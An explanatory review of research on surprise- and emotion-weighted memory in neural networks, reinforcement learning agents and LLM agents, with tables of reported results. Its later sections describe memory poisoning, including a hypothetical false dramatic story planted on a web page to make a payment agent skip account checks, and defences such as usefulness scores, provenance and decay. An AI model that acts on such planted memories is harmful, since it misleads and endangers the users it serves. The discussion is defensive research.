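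Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, every key is 1, *θ* is 0.1, *η* is 0.5 and *α* is 0. A value of 1 gives a gradient of −2 and moves the memory by 0.2, while a surprising value of 10 gives a gradient of −20 and moves it by 2. If the tokens after the surprising one produce no gradient, its carried-over update adds 1, then 0.5, and so on, so the total change approaches 4.

Behrouz and colleagues introduced this carry-over, called momentum, so that the memory would also store important information that comes after a surprise. They compare it to the way a surprising moment can hold a person's attention long enough to make the whole period memorable. But momentum is more like extended consolidation than extended attention, because the carried-over term contains only the gradients of earlier tokens. It keeps strengthening the memory of the surprising token and does nothing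 directly to store the tokens after it.

Behrouz and colleagues point out that the full rule is equivalent to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which are standard in neural network training. With a squared loss, ordinary gradient descent already takes larger steps for larger errors. Titans is unusual because it applies this rule to a memory while processing text, with step sizes that depend on the text.

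The ablation shows how much some of the parts contribute. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Version of the memory | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |
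| Linear memory | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |

Removing momentum or forgetting raised perplexity, but so did removing convolution, by almost as much, even though convolution blends information from neighbouring tokens and has no emotional counterpart. All these versions still used the gradient, so the comparison can't show how much surprise contributes. One could test this by rescaling every gradient to the same size, so that each token still moved the memory in the right direction but surprising tokens no longer moved it further.

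A comparison with an earlier system, TTT, suggests that gradient-based surprise is not enough on its own. TTT also updates its memory by gradient descent, but without momentum or forgetting. In the hardest of three tests that involved finding a fact in about 16,000 tokens of distracting text, TTT scored 0%, while the Titans memory scored 80.6% without attention.

*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), an independent reimplementation, found smaller benefits. Small models trained to fill in missing words in news articles reached 5.51% accuracy with the memory and 5.23% without it, but an ordinary model with the same training budget reached 5.58%. In a film-recommendation task, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to an established method's 0.45. When Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained only the memory on new articles,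 performance hardly changed and eventually got worse, so the rest of the network may need to adapt along with the memory.

Work on related systems raises doubts about whether such memories store surprising items at all. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports reversing the sign of the memory update in two of these systems, so that each step made the memory's errors larger. Both systems performed about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. The reversed update was also used during training, so the other parts of each network could presumably learn to use it. The experiment did not include Titans, but it shows that good results from a gradient-based memory don't prove that it works by memorising surprising items.

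The error can also be a misleading measure of surprise. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), which corrects an earlier paper on a similar memory, found that the surprise score depended on a token's position in the text, because the memory has to process some text before its errors become meaningful.

### Eight emotion-like signals

In *Biologically-inspired emotional processing for adaptive decision-making in non-stationary environments*, Kim and Kang (2026) added emotion-like signals to a decision-making program. The program, called the Emotional-Cognition Integration Architecture (ECIA), repeatedly chooses one of five actions. Each action has its own average reward, and the best action changes from time to time.

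ECIA uses simple rules to turn recent rewards into eight emotion signals. Fear rises when the reward drops by more than 0.15 from one trial to the next, joy when it exceeds 0.7, hope when it has climbed over four trials, and sadness when it averages below 0.4 over six. Anger rises when the reward is well below expectation, and curiosity when the program has tried too few of the actions. Pride rises after a run of successes, and shame after a run of failures. The signals shift the program's choices and its learning rate. It also has a memory for 15 surprising experiences and a learning rate that rises with prediction error, as in the Pearce-Hall rule.

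Kim and Kang compared ECIA with several standard algorithms in three environments. In environment A, the best action changes once, after trial 100 of 200. In B, it alternates every 40 trials. In C, it changes three times at random, with occasional false spikes in reward. UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the action with the highest average reward after adding a bonus for actions it has tried less. Its sliding-window version uses only recent rewards. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Its adaptive version gives old rewards less weight. The table shows average rewards over 3,600 runs per method in each environment.

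| Method | A: one sudden change | B: regular alternation | C: random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECIA | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.762 |
| Ordinary UCB | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.674 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.601 | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| Adaptive Thompson sampling | 0.603 | 0.554 | 0.525 |

ECIA did best in A and C, but its emotional signals contributed almost nothing in A, where removing them raised its average reward by 0.05%. Removing the memory and the adjustable learning rate together lowered the reward by 1.91%, and removing all three components lowered it by 2.24%. That still left a reward of about 0.801, which preserves nearly two thirds of ECIA's lead over ordinary UCB. Most of that lead must therefore come from the basic choice rule and its settings.

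Kim and Kang emphasise that the components work together. With all three removed, the program took 42% longer to recover from the change in A, a far larger increase than would be expected from their separate effects. But removing the emotional signals alone made recovery slightly faster.

The adjustable learning rate mattered more, and its effect depended on the environment. Replacing it with a fixed rate improved performance by 5.11% in environment B and reduced it by 5.01% in environment C. The fixed rate was 0.1, while the adjustable one started from 0.22, so these differences could come from generally slower learning as well as the loss of surprise-based adjustment.

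The large number of runs makes these averages precise, but the comparison could still be unfair. Oddly, both methods designed for changing conditions did worse than ordinary UCB in all three environments. The sliding-window method kept the latest 100 rewards for each action, so in a 200-trial run it couldn't discard any until the program had chosen one action more than 100 times. Its exploration bonus was also four times as large as ordinary UCB's. Better settings might have changed the ranking.

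ECIA also had information that the other algorithms did not use. Its memory recorded how far through the run each experience occurred, and in A and B the timing of every change was fixed. Kim and Kang acknowledge that ECIA may also have received cues about the current phase in C. They chose the thresholds for the emotional signals partly to suit these environments. The fear threshold still seems too low, because with the noise in A and C, the reward from an unchanged action would fall by more than 0.15 by chance on about a quarter of trials.

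### Learning to fear catastrophes

Prioritising learning by prediction error works poorly for disasters. Once a program has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops experiencing it, and old examples eventually drop out of the replay buffer. The network may then forget how to avoid the disaster and cause it again. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the program can't learn from a penalty it no longer replays.

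Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, tried to break this cycle by training a second network to predict danger. When a catastrophe occurs, the program puts the few situations that led up to it into a permanent "danger" store and earlier ones into a "safe" store. The fear network learns from equal numbers of each. Its output, *F*(*s′*), is the estimated probability that a catastrophe will soon follow from situation *s′*. The program subtracts a penalty from the value it would normally learn for the action that leads there:

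new target = usual target − *λF*(*s′*)

where *λ* sets the strength of the fear.

The researchers built a simple game to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge at the top. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began to move uphill constantly and fell off again. With intrinsic fear, every program stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary program never scored in the time available, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to play. In Seaquest, the program with intrinsic fear earned more points than the ordinary one but died about as often.

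Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, but this worked no better than the ordinary program. This is the best evidence among these designs that an emotion-like signal can do something that a higher replay priority can't. The fear network warns about situations that the program still has time to escape. In a pole-balancing task, a warning that began only five moves before the pole fell was too late, so the researchers labelled the 20 moves before a fall as dangerous.

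The fear network learned to recognise when a catastrophe was approaching, but the designers had to specify which events counted as catastrophes. In the Atari games, they counted every lost life. The program with fear therefore had information that the rewards alone did not provide, as well as a permanent store of examples. A stricter comparison would give the ordinary program the same penalty for dying and a permanent store of deaths, so that only the prediction of danger differed.

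Fear can also reduce reward if the best course of action passes through danger. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network, the average reward falls by at most *λε*, where *ε* is how often the best policy enters the danger zone. If that happens 1% of the time, the loss is at most 0.005 with *λ* at 0.5, as in the Atari games, but could reach 0.4 with *λ* at 40, as on the hill.

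The permanent store could cause trouble when conditions change. If a dangerous place became safe, the old examples would still mark it as dangerous, and a program that avoided it would collect few new examples to correct them. Exposure therapy addresses a similar problem in people who avoid what they fear.

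## Should AI agents keep memories by emotional intensity?

The program that runs a language-model agent must choose which stored notes to show the model before each action and, when storage is limited, which to delete. Some designers use ratings of emotional intensity to make one or both choices. In one direct test, keeping notes by emotional intensity alone worked worse than keeping them at random, but emotion may still be useful alongside other signals.

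### The Generative Agents score

A widely copied rule for choosing notes comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulation of human behaviour. Each simulated character has a memory stream, a running list of observations in plain language. Before a character acts, the program scores every observation:

score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

Recency falls exponentially with time. Relevance is how close the observation is in meaning to the current situation, which the program measures by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers representing each text's meaning. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives to the observation. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), this rates "poignancy", so it is the closest of the three to emotional intensity. The released program sets *a*, *b* and *c* to 1.

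The program first rescales each measure so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose a character is deciding how to drive to work, and three of its observations have these invented values:

| Observation | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry nearly hit the car at the junction | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| A friend got married | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
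| The lights at the junction now change faster | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The near-miss ranks first, as it probably should, but the wedding outranks the traffic lights even though it has nothing to do with the drive. This happens because the three measures are added together, so high poignancy can make up for irrelevance.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. For example, a social simulation described in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) gives each memory an importance score estimated by a language model. The original program never deletes anything from the stream, so the scheme's popularity is not evidence that importance is a good guide to what an agent should forget. A simulated person may also seem more realistic if it often recalls poignant events, whereas an assistant needs to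 recall whatever will help its user.

### Emotion as a rule for forgetting

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested emotional intensity as a rule for deciding what to keep. They used LongMemEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a long chat history and marks the turns (single messages) containing evidence for the answer. The test included all 479 questions with at least one marked turn. Each history had about 500 turns, of which the program could keep only 30%.

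The program ranked turns by a weighted sum of four factors:

- Emotional intensity is the strength of a turn's valence multiplied by its arousal, both estimated from the text.
- Reliability is higher for statements by the user than for statements by the model.
- Self-relevance is how close a turn is in meaning to what the user usually talks about.
- Goal relevance is how close it is to the agent's current goal, which here meant the topic of the ongoing session.

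Chen and Cheng learned the weights on half the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They also ran a version that defined goal relevance as closeness to the benchmark's later question. The table shows the average share of the marked turns that each rule kept.

| Rule | Future question unknown | Future question known |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors, learned weights | 77.0% | 99.3% |
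| Four factors, equal weights | 65.7% | 93.9% |
| Self-relevance only | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Reliability only | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Recency only | 36.8% | not tested |
| Random choice | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Goal relevance only | 28.6% | 97.9% |
| Emotional intensity only | 20.1% | 20.1% |

Selecting turns by emotional intensity did worse than chance because the needed turns were less likely than others to be among the most emotional. Chen and Cheng conclude that the evidence in this benchmark consists mainly of reliable facts users stated, often about themselves. People can state such facts calmly. An agent that kept only emotional messages could discard a passing mention of its user's allergy.

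Yet emotional intensity received the second-largest learned weight, 0.55. Reliability received 0.64, self-relevance 0.23 and goal relevance 0.

### How a poor rule can help in a mixture

A signal can be misleading across all turns but useful among some of them. Suppose a history has 100 turns, of which ten are needed, and the program can keep 30. In this invented example, the assistant is effusive in every message:

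| Kind of turn | Number | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| User, emotional | 10 | 4 |
| User, calm | 40 | 6 |
| Assistant, emotional | 50 | 0 |

If the program selects by emotion alone, it has 30 places for 60 emotional turns, so it keeps half of them, including on average two of the ten needed turns. If it selects by source alone, it keeps 30 of the user's 50 turns, including about six needed ones. It can do better by putting source first and using emotion to choose among the user's turns. It then keeps all ten of the user's emotional turns and half of the calm ones, including about seven needed turns.

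Equal weights would be a mistake here because a calm turn from the user would tie with an emotional one from the assistant, and the program would keep only about 5.3 needed turns on average.

Something similar may have happened in the benchmark, but the learned weight of 0.55 doesn't establish that it did. A factor's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If most turns had nearly the same emotion score, emotion would hardly change the ranking, even with a large weight.

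The way the weights were learned is another reason for caution. The method started with every weight at 1, made random changes and kept those that improved retention. A search like this tends to leave a harmless weight near 1, because lowering it wouldn't improve retention. Chen and Cheng also tested this method on artificial data in which they had made self-relevance misleading. The learned weights kept all the needed items, but self-relevance still had the second-largest weight, 1.01.

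Chen and Cheng could test how much emotional intensity contributes by removing it, relearning the other three weights on the same splits and measuring how far retention falls below 77%. They could also shuffle the emotion scores among the turns. They report neither test, but they did replace the weighted sum with a small neural network that used the same four factors. Retention was 77.3%, so more complicated combinations of these factors seem to add little.

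### Testing forgetting without the future question

Selecting turns by goal relevance kept 98% of the needed turns when the program could compare each turn with the future question, and 29% when it couldn't. But an agent has to decide what to delete before it knows what it will be asked. A test that scores memories against the future question therefore measures how well the agent can retrieve evidence it still has, not whether it would have kept that evidence.

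Once the agent has the question, it can tell how much it needs each memory, in the sense of "need" used in Mattar and Daw's theory of replay. Before that, it has to guess, and in this benchmark emotional intensity alone predicted need poorly.

Chen and Cheng measured only whether the program kept the evidence, not whether an agent could then answer the question. The learned mixture also no longer beat the best single factor when the program could keep half of the turns. A different set of questions could favour emotional turns, and surely would if people asked the agent how they had felt.

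### Relevance before salience

A program can stop an emotional memory, such as a wedding, from crowding out a more relevant one, such as the traffic lights, by filtering for relevance first instead of adding it to other scores. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. It stores facts separately from "affective" memories, which record what an event meant emotionally. Each affective memory has a salience score from 0 to 1 for its emotional importance. The agent first picks the 30 affective memories closest in meaning to the current situation, then keeps the ten with the highest salience.

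They tested the agent in three invented conflicts: a quarrel over an unpaid electricity bill, a manager who dismisses an engineer's idea, and a friend who reveals a secret. Each conflict came with 36 affective memories, ten of which the team had marked as critical to it. Selecting memories by relevance and then by salience retrieved 9.3 of the ten on average, compared with 5.0 for relevance alone. A third version, which kept all memories in one store and chose 20 by relevance, retrieved 6.7.

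This comparison is close to circular. The team wrote the memories, scored their salience and decided which ones were critical, and the critical memories nearly always had the highest scores. In the electricity quarrel, critical memories scored from 0.82 to 0.98 and no other memory scored above 0.78. Taking the ten highest-scoring memories in each conflict, without considering relevance, would find ten, nine and nine of the critical memories, exactly as many as the full method found.

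The relevance filter also excluded only 6 of the 36 memories, so the experiment can't show that it keeps out intense but irrelevant memories, which is its purpose. A stronger test would use a much larger store that included such memories. People who had not seen the salience scores would decide which memories a good response required.

Finding more of the marked memories did not clearly improve the agent's responses. Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. The full method averaged 4.76 out of 5, relevance alone 4.62 and the single store 4.60. Amanlou and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for how each person used the scale. Ratings this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, and each prompt described the conflict directly, so the model could respond sensibly without the extra memories. Amanlou and colleagues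 suggest a harder test in which the cause of the conflict is hidden across several turns.

### A guaranteed minimum for emotional items

Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, takes nearly the opposite approach and guarantees emotional items a minimum priority. A component called PriorityMap calculates

*P* = 0.2*s* + 0.25|*v*| + 0.25*r* + 0.3*g*

where *s* is how much an item stands out, |*v*| its emotional intensity, *r* its relevance to reward and *g* its fit with the agent's goals. If |*v*| is above 0.6, an "amygdala fast-path" raises *P* to at least 0.5.

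Suppose an agent reads an angry remark that has nothing to do with its task, with *s* = 0.4, |*v*| = 0.7 and zero for the rest. The formula gives the remark 0.255, but the fast-path, which ignores relevance, raises this to 0.5. The remark therefore ranks above a calm, useful note with *s* = 0.2, |*v*| = 0, *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.8, which scores 0.48.

Bering switched off components one at a time in a simulation and measured quality as the share of facts retained multiplied by the precision of retrieval. Removing PriorityMap lowered quality by 0.1% at the two easier settings and raised it by 2.0% at the hardest, so the component did not help when memory was under most strain. Because the simulation used simplified stand-ins for the working software and removed the whole component, it provides little evidence about the fast-path in particular.

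In another test, PriorityMap's rankings agreed almost perfectly with a reference ranking, but Bering points out that the reference combined the same four inputs as PriorityMap, with nearly the same weights. Like the marked memories in *PsychoAgent*, the reference ranking was not an independent measure of what mattered.

### Can an observer tell what people will remember?

An assistant might use emotion to predict which moments its user will remember and expect it to remember too, but it usually has to infer emotion from what the user says and does. In *The Emotion-Memory Link*, Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested whether outside observers' ratings of emotion match what people remember from a conversation.

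Tsfasman and colleagues used recordings of 42 people discussing the Covid-19 pandemic in small groups on video calls. After each call, participants described up to ten moments they remembered, then found those moments in the recording. Trained observers had rated each group's arousal and pleasantness for every 15 seconds of video. They measured how well these ratings matched the remembered moments, then shuffled the ratings within each recording and measured again. On every measure, the real ratings matched the remembered moments no better than the shuffled ones did.

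This doesn't contradict the laboratory evidence that people remember arousing events better. Observers rated the emotion a group displayed, which may differ from what each person felt, and conversations led by a professional moderator were probably not very arousing. The test was also coarse, because participants marked 419 moments averaging 110 seconds, enough to fill about half of the recordings if none had overlapped. Still, many agents judge emotion from similarly indirect evidence, so designers shouldn't assume that a high rating marks something the user will remember.

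### When users want the agent to remember feelings

A companion or coaching agent needs to know how its user feels. In *MemEmo*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on artificial conversations about a person's changing life and emotions. A typical conversation had about 2,000 turns. The systems had to identify emotions and their causes, update them as they changed, answer questions about past feelings, and notice when new information contradicted old information.

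The best memory system scored 43% overall, compared with 67.5% for a language model that could read the entire conversation and 25% for one that could read only the current turn. But the memory systems did better than the full-history model on questions about past feelings, scoring 60% to 70% compared with 58%, perhaps because a few selected notes were easier to use than the whole history. They did worse at updating emotions, where the best scored 38% and the full-history model 69%, and at noticing contradictions, where the scores were 28% and 91%.

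These results suggest that an agent needs to revise its emotional notes as well as keep them. If a user was furious with a colleague in March and made up with them in April, a rule that ranks notes by intensity will favour the March note, which no longer reflects how the user feels.

### When the choice of rule matters

Retention rules can look equally good because a test is easy. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared several rules on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The agent stored a summary of each attempt and retrieved up to five summaries to help with the next task. On average, it completed 86 of 100 tasks without memory, 97.5 when it kept every summary, and 96 when it kept only the newest 50.

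Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, ranks summaries by features such as success, age, how often the agent has used them, and how much they repeat others, but not by emotion. With room for 50 summaries, its two main versions completed 97.5 and 96 tasks, which was not clearly better than keeping the newest summaries.

Reddy then added three false records of failed attempts after every real one. Each false record included a copy of the current task's description, so a similarity search found it easily. The table shows the share of retrieved summaries that were relevant and successful.

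| Rule | Ordinary memory | With false records added |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Keep the newest 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, learned weights | 16.9% | 16.6% |

TraceRetain was hardly affected, but the test favoured it, because every false record was labelled a failure and the method counts failure against a record. Completed tasks still ranged only from 94 to 97 out of 100 across the rules, with no clear difference between them, so a strong model can apparently work well despite many bad examples.

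A bad emotional retention rule could therefore seem harmless on clean, easy tasks. Emotional retention rules need testing with a crowded memory store that contains misleading entries, including dramatic ones.

### Dramatic but false memories

Suppose an agent that handles payments reads a web page claiming that a child missed her operation because someone stopped to check an account number. The story is false, and a criminal wrote it to discourage checking. A language model might still rate it 9 or 10 for poignancy. If the agent stores the story, a score like the one in *Generative Agents* will favour it whenever payments come up, because it is both dramatic and relevant enough to pass a relevance filter.

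Planting false entries like this is called memory poisoning. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) tests a defence that ranks memories by how useful they have been. The system arranges an agent's history into tasks, subtasks and actions, and gives each entry a retention score. A successful action gets 0.75 and a failed one 0.30, although failures can remain available as warnings. Ranking by arousal would often favour the failures, as when a driver remembers a near-miss better than a safe journey.

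An entry's score falls whenever the program considers it for the model's next prompt but doesn't choose it. The reductions grow with each consecutive miss. For example, three misses in a row might multiply the score by 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, taking it from 0.75 to about 0.40. Time alone has no effect. The system also briefly summarises finished tasks and sets aside whole branches of the history when their scores are too low.

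The researchers ran 100 scenarios with 1,118 entries, including 409 false ones planted deliberately. With the full system, 9.7% of the entries the program selected for the model were false, and fewer than 1% of the planted entries remained available for ordinary use. No other version they tested had a lower figure on either measure. However, false information still affected 42% of the critical reasoning steps.

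When the system ran without the part that summarises and sets aside branches, every false entry remained available. Without retention scores, very few remained available, but the program chose false entries more often. Dao and colleagues warn that the scores measure usefulness, not truth, so a false entry can keep a high score if it contributes to actions that seem to succeed. Emotional intensity has the same weakness, and an attacker can raise it by choosing more dramatic words.

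### Provenance, caps and decay

Amanlou and colleagues recommend three safeguards for agents that use emotional salience: show where each memory came from, limit how often the agent can retrieve it, and let its salience fade if nothing supports it. They propose these to keep an agent from repeatedly retrieving the same memories, a problem similar to intrusive memories in people. The safeguards could also limit the harm from false entries.

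If the agent's program recorded where each memory came from (its provenance), it could give the payment story less weight because the story came from an unknown web page. Chen and Cheng's reliability factor is a simple version of this. It received the largest weight in their mixture, though they tested it on ordinary chats without planted lies. The program should record the source itself instead of taking it from the note, because a false note can name the user or the bank as its source. Provenance still won't reveal an honest mistake by a trusted user.

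Limits on retrieval matter because many systems treat a memory as more valuable each time they use it. Chen and Cheng propose a forgetting rule of this kind, although their main experiment did not use it:

forget score = *t*^0.7 / ((1 + *r*)(1 + *βV*))

Here *t* is a memory's age in days, *r* is how many times the agent has retrieved it, *V* is its value from the weighted sum, and *β* sets how much value protects it. The program deletes the memories with the highest scores first. If two memories have the same *V*, one that is 100 days old and has been retrieved nine times is as safe from deletion as one that is less than four days old and has never been retrieved. A dramatic false memory that keeps getting retrieved could therefore last indefinitely. If the program counted at most three retrievals, the 100-day-old memory would be only as safe as a never-retrieved one about two weeks old.

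Decay can be gradual and reversible. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against memory poisoning that draws on research into how people's unwanted memories weaken. The defence repeatedly lowers the weight of suspicious memories instead of deleting them at once, and restores the weight of those that prove stable and useful. A mistaken suspicion then does less damage, because the agent can recover the memory.

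But decay can also suppress a true warning that has not come up again. A user may mention a peanut allergy once and not discuss food for a year. One compromise is to keep the note but let its extra priority for emotional intensity fade. A later request for a recipe could still retrieve the allergy note because it is relevant, and the payment story would no longer rank highly just because it was dramatic. The story would still be relevant to payments, however, so the agent would also need to check its source.
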